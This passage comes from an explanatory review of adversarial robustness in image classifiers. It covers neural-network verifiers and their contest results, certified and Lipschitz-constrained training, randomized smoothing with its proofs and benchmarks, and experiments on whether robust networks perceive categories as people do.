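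*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids this limit by relating a ReLU's output to each of the inputs that make up z, rather than to z alone. In the example, h₂ also never exceeds x₁ − 0.35, because x₁ is at least 0.35 and x₂ is at most 0.15. This bound gives y ≥ 0.18 − x₂ ≥ 0.03, which is the exact answer, without any splitting. A fast verifier based on such inequalities beat the best possible triangle method.

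### What verifiers can prove today

An annual contest tests verifiers on standard problems with time limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods above and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows some of its results.

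| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
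| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The collision-avoidance networks show how much verifiers have improved. When researchers first posed verification problems on these networks, verification took days for some and never finished for others. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny and classify only about 60% of clean images correctly, yet 77 of their problems remained unsolved at a perturbation budget of 1/255. However, the designers of these problems had removed the images that a simple CROWN-like method could certify and those on which PGD could fool the network.

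Worst-case hardness doesn't make every instance of a problem hard. One set of problems consisted of logic puzzles rewritten as ReLU networks. Solving each puzzle meant determining whether up to 100 true-or-false variables could satisfy a list of conditions. This is a standard NP-complete problem, but four tools solved all 100 puzzles.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Adversarial training uses PGD to estimate the worst loss within the budget, and the estimate may be too low. Certified training uses a verifier's upper bound on that loss, which may be too high but never too low. With interval bounds, for example, it computes the lowest margin the intervals allow between the true class and each other class, then trains the network on the loss these margins give. When every margin is positive, the intervals alone prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the label.

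Tighter bounds do not necessarily train better networks. According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the best current methods that use bounds in training rely on intervals, which are among the loosest bounds available.

Part of the explanation is that training can change the network to suit the bound. The tiny network computed 0.55 − 2x₂ with two units whose dependence on x₁ cancelled out, and interval bounds can't account for that cancellation. A single unit, ReLU(0.55 − 2x₂), gives the same output near that input, and intervals bound it exactly. Training on interval bounds pushes a network towards computations that intervals can bound tightly.

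Tighter bounds can also be harder to optimise, as Jovanović and colleagues argued in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022). For instance, CROWN usually takes 0 as the lower line for a ReLU whose input range is mostly negative, and the input z itself if the range is mostly positive. If the input ranges from −0.10 to 0.09, the lower bound on the ReLU's output is 0. If a small change in the weights raises the upper end to 0.11, the lower bound drops to −0.10. The interval bound is 0 in both cases. Gradient descent works badly when the loss jumps like this.

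A network with tight interval bounds is less free to fit the data, though, so newer methods relax the requirement for tight bounds during training. SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example, and MTL-IBP averages the interval loss with the PGD loss. Neither gives a true upper bound on the loss, so a stronger verifier has to certify the finished network.

The next table compares such networks on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity budgets. Most of the figures come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). Those for MTL-IBP come from Ladner and colleagues, and the last row describes a WideResNet-70-16 from RobustBench, trained without added images.

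| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 83.5% | – | 66.0% |
| Intervals only | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 57.2% | – | 35.5% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 85.3% | 57.1% | – |

For the interval-trained network at 8/255, accuracy under attack is only 0.1 points higher than proved accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly, but it is low. The MTL-IBP network correctly classifies about as many clean images as the adversarially trained network does attacked ones. Nobody has proved that the adversarially trained network is as robust as it looks, but it has withstood strong attacks and is far more accurate.

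Some of the certified figures could rise with more computing time. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, verification was still undecided on 6.6% of test images after 1,000 seconds each, so the network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.6%. A wider version had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, but 14.3% of images were undecided, so it could be the more robust of the two.

Kaulen and colleagues found that progress at a perturbation budget of 8/255 has stalled. When they tuned the methods more thoroughly, plain interval training was still among the best for users who wanted higher clean accuracy. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Tuning on separate images gave consistently worse results, so the published figures are probably somewhat too high. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes networks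 with a built-in Lipschitz bound as the clear leaders at this budget, ahead of interval methods.

### Networks with a built-in bound

Szegedy and colleagues had already seen that a small Lipschitz constant would rule out nearby adversarial examples. Suppose that a network's whole list of logits has a known Lipschitz constant L, with both input and output changes measured in the L2 norm. If the input moves a distance r, the logits move at most Lr. The margin is the difference between two logits, and it changes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. Each then moves by Lr/√2, so the margin shrinks by 2 · Lr/√2, or √2 · Lr. The label can't change until the margin reaches zero, so it is safe within a distance of

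r = margin / (√2 · L).

The verifier needs only the logits from one run of the network. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius is about 0.24. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known.

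Finding the exact constant of an existing network is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) points out. The product of the layers' constants, which Szegedy and colleagues used, is only an upper bound and can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged and have a constant of 1. With ten such pairs, the bound would be over a million, while the true constant would still be 1.

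Designers therefore build networks from layers for which the product is a good estimate. A layer that multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, keeps all distances the same, so its constant is exactly 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep matrices orthogonal, or nearly so, during training.

- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls each weight matrix W towards an orthogonal one, but it usually stops slightly short, so the bound isn't strict.
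- A formula can turn any matrix θ into an orthogonal one, for instance exp(θ − θᵀ). For a 2 by 2 matrix, this is always a rotation, and training only chooses the angle.
- The optimiser can start from an orthogonal matrix and move only through other orthogonal matrices, by multiplying it by a small rotation at each step.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used the last approach to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They approximated each small rotation with a few terms of a series, then removed the accumulated errors once per pass through the training data by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. They also avoided ordinary convolutions, the small filters that most image networks slide across a picture. They proved that a filter on a single channel of an image whose edges wrap around preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly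 flips its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. It also replaces ReLU, which erases all differences between negative numbers, with a function that takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

A small constant alone doesn't give useful certificates, because the margins may be small too. Training can use the loss

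max(0, √2 · L · ε − margin),

where the margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. The loss reaches zero once the image has a certificate of radius ε.

The table gives certified accuracies for L2 budgets on CIFAR-10. BRONet is the network introduced in the 2025 work on block reflector layers.

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
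| BRONet (2025) | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

An L2 budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change one number in the image by 36 levels, or all 3,072 numbers by about 0.65 of a level each. Even 108/255 allows less than 2 levels per number when spread evenly, so these figures are little help in judging robustness at the L-infinity budget of 8/255. They also can't be compared with RobustBench's L2 scores, which use a larger budget of 0.5, or about 128/255.

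The largest LipNeXt network has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 36/255. BRONet, with generated images, had 52.3% and 40.7%, so the main improvement is in clean accuracy. A separately trained LipNeXt has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at a budget of 1, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. Larger networks may do better still, since making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at this budget from 22.9% to 30.0% on 400 of the ImageNet classes.

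Transformers are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another and so have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed replacement layers with finite constants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that a label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. If a network labels a panda as a gibbon, a certificate guarantees that it will label every nearby image as a gibbon too. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the test images have known labels, but a user with a new photograph usually has no known label. The budget may also include images whose true class is different, like Tramèr and colleagues' altered MNIST digits.

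Changes outside the chosen norm and budget can still fool the network, including a one-pixel shift that a viewer wouldn't notice. Verifiers can handle some of these changes. In one set of contest problems about moving a camera in a room, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 labels stable, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour in response.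 These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. This is a serious problem if the network comes from someone untrustworthy. In an honestly trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when the margin or the proved bound is close to zero.

Lipschitz certificates have a similar weakness. A common method for estimating a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one such certifier that found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 budget of 1.58, even though attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

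Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN did so once, on problems designed to hide counterexamples from attacks like PGD. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no such errors, though its makers call it "vibe-coded", meaning largely written by AI. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The contest had little way to check ACT's result, because it penalises a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had already removed images whose counterexamples were easy to find. Ladner and colleagues hope that the contest will eventually require each tool to produce a proof that others can check.

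## How does adding random noise yield a guarantee?

Verifiers work through a network layer by layer, so they struggle with large networks. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's answers, so it works with a network of any size or design. It starts from an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier. It makes many copies of an image and adds fresh Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of σ, to every number in each copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f names most often:

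g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c is most probable.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 0.5 × √3,072, or 28. An attacker who moves the image by a distance of 1 shifts the cloud of noisy copies by a small fraction of that length, so the share of copies that receive each label can change only by a limited amount, whatever f does.

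### An idea from privacy research

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics about a database without revealing anyone's record. It adds enough noise that changing one record barely affects the probability of any published result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

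Suppose the noise ensures that an allowed change to the image can raise a class's average score to at most k times its old value plus a small constant c. The same limit applies in reverse, so it also restricts how far a score can fall. The top class is then certain to stay on top if

top score > k² · runner-up's score + (1 + k) · c.

With k = 1.65, c = 0.01 and a runner-up score of 0.2, the top score must exceed about 0.57. This bound gave the first certificates for a network trained on ImageNet, but it was loose and understated how robust smoothed classifiers were.

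### How far the vote can shift

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the top class A, and pB the share for the runner-up B. The smoothed classifier returns A everywhere within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

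Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

1. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the copies form an identical cloud whose centre is r away.
2. The only known fact about f is that it assigns a share pA of the original cloud to A. The proof therefore assumes the worst f that fits this fact, the one that assigns the smallest share of the shifted cloud to A.
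3. Points further along the direction of the attack are relatively more common in the shifted cloud. The worst f therefore gives A the points furthest back, which make up much of the original cloud but little of the shifted one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about telling two distributions apart, proves that no other choice is worse.
4. Class A then fills everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. Along the attack direction, the cloud is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so this boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x.
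5. After the move, the boundary is only σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) − r ahead of the cloud's centre. A's share is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), where Φ converts a point on the bell curve back into a share.
6. By the same reasoning, B's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ, which means as long as r is less than R.

Take σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then

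R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

An attacker who moves the image a distance of 1 can reduce A's share from 99% to about 63% at worst, so A still has a majority. A distance of 1 is enough to change one number in the image from 0 to 255, or 1,000 numbers by 8 levels each.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f, because f might be the worst case in step 3. For a linear classifier, R is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. They mention a later proof that, for any base network, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Averaging over noise therefore gives a known Lipschitz bound without constraining the network's layers.

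### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit for pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. For pB they used 1 − pA, the highest value it could have, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

This shortcut certifies nothing when pA is half or less, even if the other votes are spread across many classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can still give a useful radius in such cases. For example, it gives 0.76σ when pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.05.

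The number of votes also limits the radius. If all n votes agree, the lower limit for pA at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. With 10,000 votes the radius is 3.2σ, and even a million votes would raise it only to about 4.3σ. The smoothed classifier might be stable much further out, but a larger radius can't be certified from that many votes. A small sample also reduces the radius when the votes are not unanimous. In the example with σ = 0.5, 99 votes out of 100 would certify a distance of only about 0.67 instead of 1.16.

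Each of these certificates, unlike the deterministic ones, has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so certifying 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates.

### The vote is stable, but the network is not

The guarantee applies to g, the majority vote. The base network f still has adversarial examples, and running it once on an image without added noise gives no protection. The system therefore has to add noise and take the vote every time it classifies an image.

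Even then, the guarantee describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. A real system takes a finite sample and abstains if the result is too close. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more common by moving the image almost to the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied. The certificate makes a wrong answer very unlikely within the radius, but the system may still abstain there.

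Classifying without a certificate takes 0.15 seconds for 100 votes, but certifying an ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, and proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 691 seconds for a single CIFAR-10 image on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, even with a compact network.

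### Teaching the base network to handle noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the votes are useless if the network can't recognise noisy images. Ordinary networks tolerate mild random noise, but the noise used in smoothing is much stronger. Lin and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.5 to smooth networks that had trained only on clean images. Before any attack, the smoothed networks classified 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.4% of ImageNet images correctly without abstaining. After training with noise, the figures were 63.4% and 56.5%.

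Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base network on images with the same amount of noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, which could even be an online service that returns only its answers. At an L2 radius of 0.5, this method certified 33% of ImageNet images, well below the 49% that Cohen and colleagues had reached.

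Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, got much better results by using an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. Such models train on mixtures of the form

√α · image + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α falls step by step from 1 towards 0. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the step at which (1 − α)/α equals σ². If σ is 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, α is 0.8. They multiplied the noisy image by √α, ran the denoiser once and passed the result to an ordinary classifier.

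Removing the noise in the diffusion model's usual series of small steps made the classifier less accurate than removing it in a single step. The small steps each add fresh noise, which caused the model to produce realistic details that were not in the original. A single step gave a blurrier but more faithful picture. An 18-step method that adds no fresh noise did better still, but it runs the denoiser 35 times for every vote. Training on many noise levels also helped. At σ = 0.5, a classifier got 72.3% of CIFAR-10 images right after a standard diffusion model had cleaned them, compared with 60.1% when the denoiser had been trained only on that noise level.

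### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Later methods adapt the network more closely to the noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial training to the denoiser's mistakes. It adjusts the noise during training to make the denoised image as misleading as possible, then trains the classifier on the result. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network to represent an image in much the same way at different noise levels, so the method needs no separate denoiser.

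The table gives certified accuracies on ImageNet at three L2 radii. Where it lists more than one σ, each figure is for the σ that did best at that radius.

| Method | σ | Votes per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 0.25 or 0.5 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 29% |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 0.25 or 0.5 | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% |
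| Lei and colleagues (2025) | 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 0.5 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 56% |

All of these are well above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network reached at a radius of 1, though the network's certificate is deterministic and takes only one run to compute.

The ranking of the methods is less certain. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so sampling error alone could move their figures by nearly ten points. Carlini and colleagues used a very strong classifier, with 88.6% accuracy on clean images. When Lei and colleagues repeated that method with a smaller classifier, it certified 61.0% of images at a radius of 0.5, three points less than their own network did.

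Results on CIFAR-10 have improved less at small radii. At a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of pictures with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 votes, after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% with 10,000 votes, and Lei and colleagues 61.4% with 100,000. At a radius of 1, though, Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 46.6%, compared with 35.5% for Carlini and colleagues and 22% for Cohen and colleagues.

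Lin and colleagues report a much higher 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, in only 0.7 seconds per image. Their method estimates the vote shares from a linear approximation of the network near the image, rather than by counting votes. The network had not trained on noise, and when Lin and colleagues counted votes for such a network, only 8.4% of images passed even at a radius of zero. The linear approximation evidently fails for noise this strong, so the 81.1% can't be treated as certified accuracy for the network's vote.

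The average certified radius, which many papers report, can also mislead. It counts misclassified images as zero. A classifier that calls every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right on a tenth of them, and its vote never changes, so adding more noise raises its average radius. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that such trivial classifiers can score arbitrarily well. They also found that training methods that raised the average also consistently made networks less robust on hard images.

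### The accuracy lost to noise

More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the picture. With Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet classifier, clean accuracy fell from 88.6% without smoothing to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0. At σ = 0.25, however, 10,000 votes aren't enough to certify any image at a radius of 1.

Noise can also eliminate a class. If the region that f assigns to a class is small or narrow, strong noise pushes most of the noisy copies out of it, and the class loses the vote even at the region's centre. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that in such cases the certified radius first grows with σ and then drops to zero. In one of its examples, the largest achievable radius also shrinks as the number of dimensions increases.

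Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, reduced the conflict by choosing σ separately for each image. Because an attacker might try to change the chosen σ, a second smoothed network chooses it and certifies that the choice stays the same for nearby images. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two chances of error are added together. On ImageNet, one such system had 74.0% clean accuracy and certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0, using 10,000 votes. On CIFAR-10, certification took about 60% longer than with ordinary smoothing.

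### Small changes to every pixel

Gaussian smoothing is much less effective against L-infinity attacks, which can change every number in the image. If each of d numbers changes by ε, the change has an L2 length of ε√d. An L2 radius of R therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√d. The L2 radius of 1.16 in the worked example gives an L-infinity radius of about 5/255 on CIFAR-10 but less than 1/255 on an ImageNet picture with 150,528 numbers.

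Covering the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 requires a certified L2 radius of about 1.74. Sun, Mao and Vechev's system certified 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75, whereas networks trained with interval bounds certify about 35% at 8/255. A smoothed classifier trained for large radii would narrow this gap. On ImageNet, covering the usual budget of 4/255 requires a radius of about 6.1. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, σ would have to be at least 1.6, more than the range from black to white.

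Three papers from 2020 proved that other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that for a fixed L-infinity budget, the noise on nearly every pixel must grow in proportion to √d, whatever its distribution. Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution at every pixel, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Yang, Duan and colleagues found in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* a similar limit for every method that relies only on vote shares, though a certificate that also used information about the network's internals could avoid it.

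Higher resolution alone need not reduce robustness, as with Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged digits. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture remains recognisable under stronger noise. If the picture's width and height both double, σ and the L2 radius can double too, which offsets the doubling of √d.

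## Does a robust classifier see categories as people do?

A robust network keeps its label when an attacker adds faint patterns that people would miss, possibly because it relies on what people look at, such as an animal's ears and muzzle. Robust accuracy can't confirm this, because it shows only that labels stay the same when a photograph is changed slightly. Several groups have therefore compared robust networks with people directly, and their results seem at first to conflict.

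### Gradients that people can read

Anyone with a network's weights can display the gradient of its loss as a picture of what the network responds to. Tsipras and colleagues did this for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients traced edges and other visible parts of the object.

Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training. For a nine-class version of ImageNet, they trained with an L2 budget of 1 and attacked with one of 40. Attacking an ordinary network produced a noisy version of the original photograph, but attacking a robust one often produced something that looked like another class. Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that people also ignore, which brings it closer to human vision. They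 called these experiments exploratory, and their evidence was example pictures.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect in networks that used randomized smoothing instead of adversarial training. But more robustness doesn't always make gradients more meaningful. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared gradients with the direction that makes an image more typical of the data, as a stand-in for human judgement. The gradients matched that direction most closely at an intermediate level of robustness, and less closely beyond it.

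### Changing people's answers with a robust network

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether changes that alter how a robust network classifies an image also alter how people classify it. They used PGD to alter photographs of animals, running it on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on three adversarially trained ones with L2 training budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They then showed each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds to people recruited online, who chose one of nine categories.

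The changes had an L2 length of up to 30, while two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. But a change of length 30, spread evenly over the image, shifts every pixel value by about 20 levels out of 255, five times the usual limit for ImageNet.

Random changes of this size had almost no effect. People made errors on 13.4% of the randomly altered images and 11.6% of the clean ones, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Changes designed with the ordinary network also did very little. But when the changes were designed with the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. Changes designed with the network trained at a budget of 1 were much less effective, and those designed with the one trained at 10 were somewhat less effective.

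Gaziv and colleagues could also steer people towards a chosen category. With changes of length 30, people picked the target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, limited to the same length, didn't work at all. The disruption was about as strong when people saw the images for 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on brief viewing. Disrupting people's choices as often as those of a second robust network took changes about twice as large.

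The experiment counted any answer other than the original category as an error. But if the altered photograph of a dog now contains a recognisable bird, "bird" is a reasonable answer, as it was for some of Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images. The results are therefore weak evidence that people have adversarial examples in the usual sense, but much better evidence that a robust network's gradient points towards changes that matter to people. A later experiment with macaques, by Gaziv, DiCarlo and colleagues (2025), supports this. Images altered with the help of a model changed the activity of chosen sites in the monkeys' visual cortex by about as much as the model predicted.

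### Do attacks on ordinary networks affect people?

More sensitive experiments have found that changes designed with ordinary networks do affect people slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks at once and blurred the input to some of them to imitate the eye. An image that fools all ten probably relies on patterns that all ten use, and people may use those patterns too. The L-infinity budget was 32 levels, large enough for people to notice the changes but too small to alter what the picture showed.

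The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a series of high-contrast random patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. People made more mistakes with the real attack than with the control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same data and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. By comparison, the attack fooled two networks, neither used to design it, on 57% to 89% of images, and the upside-down version fooled them on at most 1.5%.

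A second test checked whether the attack had merely made the pictures harder to recognise. Participants saw, for example, an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and had to call it either a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's target more often than chance, which damage to the image alone wouldn't explain.

Veerabadran and colleagues also removed the time limit and used smaller budgets, from 2 to 16 levels. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, but the attack had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When asked which version looked more like a cat, people tended to choose the one pushed towards "cat", and the same held for trucks. Across three such experiments, with nearly 400 participants each, people chose the version that the networks scored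 higher for the category in question about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

At the smallest budget in this experiment, people agreed with the attack on 52% of trials, while a network that was not used to design the attack agreed on 85.3%. Chance was 50%, so the network's rate was about 18 times as far above chance as people's. People also rarely misclassified a single altered image, even at a budget of 16 levels. Veerabadran and colleagues found a reliable bias in human judgement, but it appears mainly when the original picture gives people no other reason to prefer one answer.

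Forced choices can also exaggerate how much people and networks have in common. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess the label a machine would give. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that many of these correct answers were educated guesses based on superficial cues such as colour. When they controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

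### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four adversarially trained ImageNet networks on pictures that were not close to any particular photograph. Two of the networks were convolutional and two were transformers, and their robust accuracies ranged from 42% to 62% against perturbations of up to 4/255.

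For each picture, they assigned different classes to two of the networks, say "lion" to network 1 and "race car" to network 2. They then adjusted the input to an image generator to minimise

−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' confidences. This sum is small only if both networks confidently give their assigned answers. The search didn't use gradients, so masked gradients couldn't distort it. It produced 1,008 pictures, and ten people judged each one, choosing between the two classes without a time limit. The table shows how often each kind of prediction matched an individual participant's choice.

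| Prediction from | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Those designed using that network | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four networks | Those designed using two others | 64.6–72.0% |
| Each of 17 other robust networks | All | 60.7–73.2% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | All | 85.9% |

The first row's average had to be 50%, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and every choice that matched one contradicted the other. That makes the result less damning than it looks. The row still shows that none of the four networks is clearly closer to people than the ones it was compared with. In a simulation where people's choices followed one of the networks, that network would have scored at least 85%.

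The 17 other networks are a fairer test, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to design the pictures. On these pictures, the networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, less often than participants agreed with one another (81.3%). The gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary photographs, because two robust networks disagreed on every picture.

Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree significantly better with people, though with so few networks the experiment could have detected only a strong relationship. All 21 networks were robust, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to people than ordinary training does. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work in which Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte compared ordinary networks with robust ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found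 that people tended to agree more with the robust network.

### Different pictures with the same internal values

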